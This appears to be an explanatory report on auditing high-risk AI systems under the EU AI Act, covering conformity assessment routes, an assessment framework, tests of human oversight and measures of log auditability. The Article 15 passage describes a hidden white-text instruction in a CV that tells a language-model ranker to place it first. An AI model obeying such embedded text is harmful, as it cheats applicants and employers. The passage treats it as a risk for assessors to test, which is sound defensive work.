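# Assessing and auditing AI systems under the EU AI Act: what to measure and what research is missing

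## What does auditing an AI system under the EU AI Act involve?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, places transparency duties on some systems, and sets no specific rules for most others. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or denies people a loan.

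Before a company may sell a high-risk system in the EU, it has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of these systems, the company checks its own product, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark without any outside review. The value of that declaration depends on what the company measured, how well it did so, and whether someone else would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

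### Audits and auditability

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a system or organisation against stated requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also includes independence in the definition. That would exclude most of the checks the AI Act requires, so it seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree. The Act's term for the check before sale is "conformity assessment", the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements.

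Auditability is the degree to which a system, its records and its makers allow an audit to reach a sound result. It differs from transparency and explainability, though people often confuse them. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Explainability is whether a person can understand how the system arrives at its outputs. Verma and colleagues point out that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, although both properties help the auditor.

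An auditor can check an AI system that is neither explainable nor transparent to the public if the right records exist. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a large neural network. Even its engineers can't say in plain terms why one applicant scored 610 and another 640, and the bank publishes nothing about the model. But it has kept every version of the model and its training data, a log of each application with its score, and every test result, with the thresholds it set beforehand. With access to all this, an auditor can rerun old applications, compare error rates between groups of applicants, and check that the bank's declared accuracy matches what it measured. If the bank instead used a ten-line points table posted on its website, the system would be highly explainable, because any applicant could work through it by hand. But if nobody had recorded where the points came from or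 how past borrowers fared, an auditor couldn't tell whether the table predicts anything.

COMPAS, which US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a real system that was only partly auditable. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula and weights secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did and found that, among those who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues present the case as a failure of auditability, which is fair if auditability is treated as a matter of degree. Outsiders could find a disparity in the scores, but they could not examine how the system produced them.

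### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk by its use. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, such as credit scoring under essential services.

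A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. A provider that relies on this exception must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system in an EU database. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and it is hard to see how a credit scorer for individuals could avoid profiling.

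Annex I instead lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under a 2026 amendment, software that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

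### Who the provider and the deployer are

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional setting. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own system and uses it is both.

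The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26 of the 2024 text published by the Council of the EU, they must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs that are under their control.

A deployer can become a provider, sometimes unintentionally. Under Article 25, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank becomes a provider if it repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to rate loan applicants. The bank must then assess a system whose underlying model it did not build and may know little about.

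To address this, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, the duty lapses if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, and a cautious vendor can easily put that in its terms. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. When a system is built on someone else's model, much of what an auditor can check will depend on that agreement.

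### What the provider has to show

The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 adds a requirement for the provider's organisation.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance |
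| 10, data | Use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Draw up documents that demonstrate compliance before the system goes on the market, and keep them up to date |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, so that they can interpret its output |
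| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and hold it throughout the system's life |
| 17, quality management | Run the organisation by written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and accountability |

Transparency has a narrower meaning in Article 13 than the general one above. It covers what the deployer needs to know, so a provider can comply without telling the public anything about the model.

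The Act also sets minimum periods for keeping evidence. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A borrower may take years to default, so a lender that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of them before anyone could know whether the scores were right.

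### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act uses phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and "sufficiently representative" without specifying what a provider should measure or how much is enough. It leaves most of that detail to harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards take legal effect once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal.

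If a provider's system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements, so conforming to a standard on quality management does not create a presumption that a credit-scoring system is accurate. An authority with contrary evidence can still find that the system breaches the Act.

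Following the standards is voluntary. A provider may use other means, but Article 17 then requires it to document them, and it must justify them without the presumption of conformity. If standards are not delivered, or do not sufficiently protect fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation last updated in October 2026, notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models does not carry it. Neither does an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, unless a harmonised standard adopts it.

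The Act also contains some narrower presumptions of conformity. A system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting where it will be used, such as a credit scorer for Spanish borrowers built on Spanish loans, is presumed to meet the part of Article 10 that requires data to fit that setting. A system with certain cybersecurity certificates is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

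### The two routes of Article 43

Article 43 provides two conformity assessment procedures for systems in Annex III. Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider alone checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most four years before reassessment.

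Providers of systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III must use internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body. These areas include hiring, exams, credit, policing and border control.

The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation of people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal assessment and a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has applied the standards only in part or not at all. If the Official Journal has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Most of the standards are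 still in development, so a biometric provider starting today would have to plan for outside assessment.

Among Annex III systems, only the biometric ones can currently need a notified body, as the recitals to the 2026 amending law (available on EUR-Lex) confirm. Verma and colleagues also describe notified bodies as external auditors of systems in employment, education, law enforcement and government services, but Article 43 does not support this. The 2026 amendment did not change this, since the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* differ only in the paragraph on products.

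The Commission can change this by extending all or part of Annex VII to the other areas. In doing so, it must consider how effective internal control, a form of self-assessment, has been at preventing or minimising risks, and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on more work.

### Products under Annex I

Products follow a separate path, which changed substantially in 2026. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws, including those on medical devices and radio equipment. For products under these laws, the provider uses the product law's assessment procedure, which also includes the AI Act's requirements and an assessment of the quality management system. A maker of diagnostic software therefore goes through one assessment for both the medical device law and the AI Act.

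Whether a notified body takes part depends on the product law. A product's AI is high-risk only if that law requires third-party assessment, but some product laws let manufacturers avoid the third party by applying harmonised standards in full. The amended Article 43 preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

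Some systems fall under both annexes. Triaging emergency patients is an Annex III use, and software that does it may also be a medical device. The amendment makes clear that the product-law procedure takes precedence, so an outside assessor may have to assess a system that would otherwise have gone through internal control.

Section B covers sectors such as civil aviation, where the Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own rules. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in 2026. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

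### When the rules apply

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). Under the current text on EUR-Lex, the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

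Much of the Act already applies. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties followed on 2 August 2025, and most of the rest on 2 August 2026. A further ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 43 also formally applies, because the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the Act, but providers have nothing to assess a system against until the requirements start to apply.

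A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is also exempt from conformity assessment unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without an assessment. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

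## Which properties and processes must an assessment check?

Before an assessor can check whether a system has "an appropriate level of accuracy", someone has to turn the phrase into a question with a definite answer. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, a high-risk use under Annex III. Article 15 also requires the company to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An assessor could derive from this the criterion that the declared figure must match how the system performs on applications it has not seen before. The method would be to run the system on a few hundred new applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and to compare the results. The evidence would be the applications, the recruiters' judgements, the system's rankings and the calculation.

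Most of the judgement in an assessment goes into choosing the criterion. A company that overstates its accuracy would fail the criterion above, but a company could declare a poor figure, achieve it, and pass. Some criteria are so loose that a provider could meet them by producing a document. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, has assessors ask whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality datasets. A document may be enough to answer the first question, but to answer the second, assessors must decide what quality means and then measure it.

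### The framework of Buscemi and colleagues

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into 66 activities that an assessor can carry out. The team works at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden.

Buscemi and colleagues sort the requirements into 11 groups. Seven follow the principles in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines are not binding, and the framework uses their principles only as headings for the legal obligations. The other four groups cover organisational duties that the Act specifies but the guidelines barely address. They split the 11 groups into 48 sub-requirements and attach at least one activity to each.

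Every activity is either a control or a test. A control is a check that a safeguard, process or document exists and is adequate. A test is a measurement of how the data, model or system behaves. Buscemi and colleagues treat the two as complementary because controls establish who is accountable for what and tests provide empirical evidence.

Every activity also has one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the processes around them, and the final product, meaning the deployed system and its interaction with people. For example, checking that only authorised staff can open the training data is a control on processes, and checking whether a model's confidence scores match its actual performance is a test of the model. Buscemi and colleagues chose four broad targets over more detailed lifecycle models so that lawyers and regulators could use the framework as easily as engineers.

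| Group | Origin | Activities | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Ethics guidelines | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Ethics guidelines | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | Ethics guidelines | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | Ethics guidelines | 8 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Ethics guidelines | 5 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Ethics guidelines | 3 | 1 |
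| Accountability | Ethics guidelines | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | AI Act | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | AI Act | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | AI Act | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | AI Act | 4 | 0 |

The framework has 53 controls and 13 tests. Forty-five activities include processes among their targets, and only nine include the model.

To decide what each activity should involve, Buscemi and colleagues looked for authoritative descriptions of existing practice in organisations. Most of their sources are not binding, such as ISO and IEC standards, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, web accessibility guidelines, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The exception is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they included because organisations already have working procedures for complying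 with it. Where none of these sources described a technical procedure in enough detail, they used scientific papers, selected by citations, venue and connection to something measurable.

This approach ties the framework to established practice, but it also adds checks that the Act does not require. The human oversight group includes informed consent and the ability to opt out, although Article 14 is about the people who supervise a system and does not mention either. Another activity is to verify that the organisation has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer, which Articles 9 to 15 and 17 do not require. No activity covers people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which Article 14 mentions, or the rule that two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

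Buscemi and colleagues say their mapping is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. A provider could complete all 66 activities and still breach the Act, or fail some of them without breaching it.

### One control and one test for each requirement

Here is how the requirements could become checkable for the CV-ranking system.

| Requirement | What the provider must show | A control, and its evidence | A test, and its evidence |
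|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | It has identified foreseeable risks, reduced them, and judged the remaining risk acceptable | Look in the risk register for a measure and a named decision-maker for each risk. Evidence: the dated register | Score pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, before and after the provider's fix. Evidence: the pairs and their scores |
| Data (Article 10) | The data suit the purpose and represent the applicants, and the provider has examined them for bias | Check that records give the origin and labelling method of each dataset. Evidence: the dataset descriptions | Compare the people in the data with actual applicants, and have recruiters relabel a sample. Evidence: the comparison and the disagreement rate |
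| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The file is complete and current | Compare the file with the list in Annex IV and with the version on sale. Evidence: the completed comparison | Have an engineer who did not write the file use it to reproduce a reported result. Evidence: both results |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | The system logs events automatically | Check the log settings and who can alter the logs. Evidence: the settings and access list | Submit 100 known applications and look for them in the log. Evidence: the matching entries |
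| Transparency (Article 13) | Deployers can interpret the output and know its limits | Check the instructions for the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. Evidence: the instructions | Have recruiters read the instructions and interpret sample rankings. Evidence: their marked answers |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Check that a stop function exists and who may use it. Evidence: the design document and permissions | Plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Evidence: each reviewer's decisions |
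| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The system reaches an appropriate level of each and maintains it | Check for a backup plan and a declared accuracy figure. Evidence: the plan and instructions | Measure accuracy on new CVs, then reformat them or add hidden text and measure again. Evidence: all the rankings |
| Quality management (Article 17) | The organisation works by written procedures | Pick ten model updates and look for the approvals that the procedures require. Evidence: the approval records | None, because the requirement concerns the organisation, not how the system behaves |

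Most of these controls resemble ones in the framework. Most of the tests go further, because they require someone to measure something.

Risk management is harder to assess than the table suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and later account for what it learns from monitoring the system on the market. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those it cannot eliminate. It should also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges it or by what standard.

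Article 9 is more specific about testing, because it requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds in advance. For the CV-ranking system, the metric could be the share of qualified applicants that it wrongly places in the bottom half, and the threshold could require that share to be below 5%, with 95% confidence. An assessor can check whether the provider recorded both before it saw the results. None of the framework's nine risk-management activities includes this check, and two of them mainly concern whether the system is high-risk.

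The easiest test of the data is to compare the dataset with the people the system will rank. If a quarter of the applicants are over 50 but only 3% of the CVs in the training data come from people over 50, the provider needs to explain the gap. But a dataset can match the applicants' demographics and still teach the system the wrong thing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data governance must also cover the provider's assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company might label past applicants as suitable if an employer hired them. The labels then record employers' choices, including any prejudice in them, rather than who could do the job. Comparing demographics would not reveal this, but having recruiters relabel a sample might, if they don't share the same prejudices.

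If a company builds its software entirely from hand-written rules, without training a model, its testing data must still meet the requirements of Article 10.

An assessment must check that technical documentation is correct as well as complete. Annex IV lists the required contents, starting with the system's purpose, provider and version, so an assessor can check completeness by ticking off each item. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. But a complete file can still contain errors. For example, if an engineer follows the file's description of an accuracy test and gets 81% where the file reports 88%, either the description or the figure needs correcting.

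Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy concerns ordinary inputs, while robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV whose unusual layout the software misreads. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists several kinds, including tampered training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. For example, an applicant could add an instruction in white text on a white background for a language model to rank the CV first. A system could do well on ordinary CVs and still follow such instructions every time, so an assessor needs separate results for each property. The assessor also needs to check systems that keep learning after release for feedback loops, in which biased outputs later become training data.

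The law firm CMS describes how the consultation draft of a European standard, prEN 18286, turns the quality management requirements in Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. This is a sensible approach to a duty on the organisation, but a model released under sound procedures can still be inaccurate.

### Human oversight, from the article to the evidence

A control and a test can differ most for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable people to override and stop the system, understand its limitations, and interpret its output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

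*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical studies. One item on its sample checklist is a stop button that lets the overseer intervene. An assessor of the CV-ranking system would find the button, save a screenshot and tick the box. A more careful assessor would press it halfway through a batch of applications, because Article 14 requires the system to stop in a safe state. The state would not be safe if applicants the system had not yet ranked were left marked as rejected.

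But a working button is of little use if nobody knows when to press it. A recruiter has to notice that a ranking is wrong before overriding it or stopping the system, so a test should measure whether recruiters notice. Langer and colleagues suggest having overseers monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. They do not run such a study, but an invented example shows how one could work.

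The assessor takes 400 past applications that a panel of senior recruiters has already judged. In 50 cases, the assessor changes the system's output so that a well-qualified applicant appears near the bottom. The panel agrees with the other 350 rankings. Reviewers then go through all 400 at their normal pace, without knowing where the errors are. They correct 15 of the 50 planted errors and wrongly overturn 20 of the 350 sound rankings:

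- catch rate = 15 / 50 = 30%
- false alarm rate = 20 / 350 ≈ 6%

The assessor needs both numbers, because a reviewer who overturned every ranking would catch all the errors. A small sample also makes the catch rate imprecise. With 50 planted errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%, and it would be wider if some reviewers were much better than others.

A comparison group can help to explain the result. Suppose similar recruiters judge the same applications without seeing the system's rankings and recognise 35 of the 50 well-qualified applicants. The CVs then contained enough information, and seeing the rankings made reviewers more likely to miss it. The difference between the two groups directly measures this automation bias. If the comparison group recognised only 16, the rankings would not be the main problem. The reviewers might need more time or better training in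 reading CVs, and warning them about automation bias would achieve little.

The control provides a screenshot and a list of permissions as evidence, while the test provides the applications, the panel's judgements, the instructions to reviewers and all the reviewers' decisions. Another assessor could use the test records to recalculate the rates or to argue that the planted errors were too obvious.

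Reviewers in a study like this meet an error in every eighth ranking, so they may stay more alert than they would in a real job, where errors could be rarer. They also work for the deployer, their employer, but the provider must complete its assessment before selling the system. Article 14 lets the provider specify some oversight measures for the deployer to put in place. The provider would therefore have to test these with stand-in recruiters and assume that its customers' staff will perform similarly. Langer and colleagues warn that findings may not transfer easily between contexts. They also point to the cost, the expertise required, and uncertainty about whether to repeat the study after each system update or change of staff.

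As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical study if the checklist result isn't clear enough. This seems too weak for the stop button, because the checklist gives a clear result about something less important, so no study would follow. It would be better to require a study whenever the provider relies on human reviewers to reduce a serious risk. For example, if the risk register lists "a recruiter checks every ranking" as the safeguard against wrongful rejection, the provider should know how often recruiters catch one.

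Article 14 gives no basis for judging whether it is enough for reviewers to catch 30% of errors, but an employer that knows the rate can act on it. An employer assessed under the framework of Buscemi and colleagues might never learn the rate, because all seven of the framework's activities on human oversight are controls. One of them is to assess whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could run a study to do this, but could also satisfy the requirement by reading a job description.

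### The automotive case

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the framework with a system they are analysing with Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. Electronic components in a modern vehicle exchange data over an internal network, and an attacker who gets into it could endanger the vehicle. The system monitors the traffic, uses machine learning and explicit logical rules to flag possible intrusions, and shows engineers why it flagged them.

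The resulting table has 43 entries, each describing what one part of the framework means for this system. Some describe work the developers have completed, such as running baseline models under heavy simulated traffic and testing the system with synthetic attacks. Others are instructions, for example to provide a fallback mode if the model fails, to write a datasheet for the dataset, and to watch for changes in network traffic after software updates. One describes a notice that future versions will display to tell people that the AI is active.

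None of the entries gives a measured result. The performance entry requires the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic, robustness to noise and calibration curves, but gives no values. A reader can't tell what proportion of attacks the system detects or whether it would pass an assessment.

The case shows that engineers can use the framework to organise their evidence and find missing work. But some of the headings fit this system only when read loosely. The entry on fairness in data is about balancing different types of attack, not groups of people. "Stakeholder engagement" means that security experts and engineers reviewed the detection rules. The channel for contesting outcomes is an internal tool for reporting false alarms and missed attacks. There are no entries for societal and environmental well-being.

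It is also an awkward example of a high-risk system. The case table classifies it as high-risk because of its safety role and critical infrastructure. However, the Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I, so its requirements would apply to a vehicle component mainly through that sector's rules. The framework deliberately leaves out sector-specific standards, including the main one on functional safety in road vehicles. Assessing a hiring or credit system would have tested more directly what most providers will have to do.

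### What the framework's tests leave unmeasured

The Scania table lacks results partly because of how the framework's tests are worded. For five of the 13 tests, the assessor only has to establish that someone else did the testing or analysis: stress testing, deliberate fault injection, simulated attacks, examining datasets for gaps, and applying fairness metrics to protected groups. Read literally, the wording would let a system fail every simulated attack and still meet the requirement, because the provider did conduct the attacks.

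Three more tests, which cover monitoring for changes in the data, tracking energy use, and compiling evidence of performance, mostly check whether a mechanism or file exists. By the framework's definitions, these eight tests are closer to controls. Of the remaining five, calibration is the clearest measurement. It checks whether a model's confidence matches its performance. If the CV-ranking system gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about 80 of them should turn out to be suitable. Even for calibration, the framework does not specify how large a discrepancy is acceptable.

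Other guidance has the same weakness. The *Article 15* page from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded", and a provider could truthfully answer yes even if its reports were very poor.

There is a reasonable case for wording tests this way. Assessors often review evidence that the provider has already produced, and repeating every experiment would be wasteful. A framework for all high-risk systems also can't set one accuracy figure for both exam marking and border control. Buscemi and colleagues expect others to add metrics and procedures for particular sectors.

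But the framework could set no pass marks and still require an assessor to look at the results. Since Article 9 already obliges providers to define metrics and thresholds before testing, the entry for each test could list the metric, the threshold, the date the provider set the threshold, and the result. This would expose providers that had no threshold or changed it after seeing the results, though it would not show whether the threshold was strict enough. It would also help with a problem Langer and colleagues raise, that a provider can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

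For some requirements, providers would struggle to fill in even the first field. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications about evaluating AI systems against the seven principles in the ethics guidelines. It identifies a range of established metrics for fairness but mostly offers only starting points for the other six principles, including human oversight.

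## How can one measure whether a system is auditable at all?

Suppose an assessor finds that a CV-ranking system puts 12% of qualified applicants in the bottom half, which fails the provider's limit of 5%. At another company, the assessor finds that nobody kept the old applications, that each model update overwrote the previous version, and that the engineer who chose the training data has left. This second system may be excellent, but nobody can tell. Neither company has shown that it meets the Act's requirements, but the first has to fix its model, while the second has to fix its records. An assessment that allows only "met" and "not met" would hide that difference. A better one would add a third verdict, "could not be determined", and name the missing evidence.

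### Five conditions and a measure for each

Verma and colleagues name documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for an audit, but do not say how to measure them. Other researchers have since published formulas for measuring logs. The remaining indicators in this table are proposals.

| Condition | Indicator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable data and design decisions | Share of sampled training records and design choices that the assessor can follow back to a source, a date and a reason | Proposal, adapted from a published measure |
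| Complete logs | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and share of the necessary fields that each entry contains | Published formulas |
| Reproducible results | Share of the provider's reported results that an outside engineer can obtain again, within a tolerance fixed beforehand | Proposal |
| Sufficient access | Share of planned checks that the assessor was able to carry out | Proposal |
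| People who can answer | Share of sampled design choices that a named person can explain from the records within five working days | Proposal |

The log formulas come from *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software:

- coverage = relevant actions with a log entry / all relevant actions
- completeness = average share of the necessary fields present, across the actions that have an entry

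An assessor needs to measure both coverage and completeness. Suppose each entry for the CV-ranking system should contain the application, the model version, the settings, the score and the recruiter's decision. If the log has an entry for every application but each entry contains only the score, coverage is 100% and completeness is 20%.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) instead measures gaps by time. Its score is 1 minus the share of a period that has no recorded decisions. This suits a robot that makes decisions constantly, but it could mislead in hiring. A log that fails for one day in thirty would score 97% even if a third of the applications arrived that day.

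The closest published measure of traceability is in *Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data* (2026), which describes a system for checking climate data. The measure is the share of flagged anomalies for which the records show the whole path from the source, through each processing step, to the alert. The full system scored 94.7%, compared with 61.2% without the component that replays past processing. The developers measured their own system, but the gap shows that engineering choices can greatly affect auditability.

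Measuring reproducibility requires a tolerance because training and testing often involve randomness. If a provider reports 20 results and an outside engineer reproduces 17 of them to within half a percentage point, the reproducibility indicator is 85%, and the provider must explain the other three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the same idea to auditors, suggesting that they register their test protocols in advance.

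A company can easily appear to meet the last condition by producing an organisation chart. Verma and colleagues warn that companies' internal arrangements can obscure who is responsible, sometimes on purpose. The assessor should therefore pick specific choices, such as the decision to drop incomplete CVs from the training data, and ask who made them and why. The five-day limit is arbitrary, but without a limit the company could spend months inventing a reason.

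What counts as a good value will depend on the system. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) calls for grading schemes adapted to each use. It seems reasonable to expect more complete records from a border authority than from a company whose customers can easily appeal.

### An example with 200 decisions

Suppose the assessor draws 200 rankings at random from the CV-ranking system's log and tries to reconstruct each one. This means finding the application, model version and settings, rerunning the model to get the same score, and establishing what the recruiter did with it. If the assessor succeeds with 184 of them, the estimated share of the whole log that can be reconstructed is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%.

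So the company has kept most of what an auditor needs. The figure doesn't measure how good the rankings were, and a system that always ranked the best applicant last could still score 100%.

The 16 failures can change the verdict. Suppose experienced recruiters review the 184 reconstructed rankings and find 9 of them wrong. That is 4.9%, just under a limit of 5%. But the other 16 could all be right or all be wrong:

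- lowest possible error rate = 9 / 200 = 4.5%
- highest possible error rate = (9 + 16) / 200 = 12.5%

The assessor can't tell whether even these 200 rankings met the limit. Ignoring the 16 failures would mean assuming they resemble the rest, but missing records often differ. For example, recruiters might have overridden 20 of the 200 rankings, with 12 of the 16 failures among them. The assessor could then reconstruct 98% of the ordinary cases (176 of 180) but only 40% of the overridden ones (8 of 20), and would know very little about human oversight. If all 16 failures came from the same week, the company might have overwritten a model version, leaving every ranking from that week in doubt. An assessor should therefore break down the failures by date, model version, outcome and group of applicants before accepting the 92% figure.

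The log may also omit some decisions entirely. To check, the assessor needs a list from another source, such as the employer's own record of applications received. If 80% of those applications appear in the log and the assessor can reconstruct 92% of the logged decisions, the assessor can reconstruct about 74% of all decisions (0.80 × 0.92).

Measuring auditability also requires deciding how to score partial reconstructions. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* counts a decision only if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) instead scores each decision by the share of required evidence that is present and tied to it. A ranking with four of five required items would score 0.8. But if the missing item is the model version, nobody can rerun the ranking, so the strict count seems safer as the main figure.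 Partial scores can still show what to fix. In a small pilot with one example per platform, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) found records between 42.9% and 85.7% complete, with the AI agent's reasoning missing on all six vendors' platforms.

### Article 12 logs as evidence

The Act requires automatic logging throughout a system's lifetime, but mostly lets the provider decide what to log. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring.

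The AI Act sets a minimum list of what logs must contain for remote biometric identification systems, but not for other systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, the biometric systems' logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

A provider could therefore comply with Article 12 and still have logs of little use in an audit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this argument about human oversight. An entry such as "user 14 approved, 10:32" shows that someone clicked a button, but not whether user 14 opened the CV or could see why the applicant ranked low. The entry can't support a finding that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

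It may also be hard to establish which model was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Act points towards a need to verify model versions but doesn't define how to do it. The framework of Buscemi and colleagues helps by including controls on version history and the origins of models and datasets, but an assessor could complete these controls without trying to reconstruct a decision.

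Tampering is also a concern, because under internal control the provider keeps the logs it later uses to assess itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between general calls for traceability and the tamper-evident logs that organisations would need. Existing tools for tracking datasets, code versions and settings mostly serve developers' needs.

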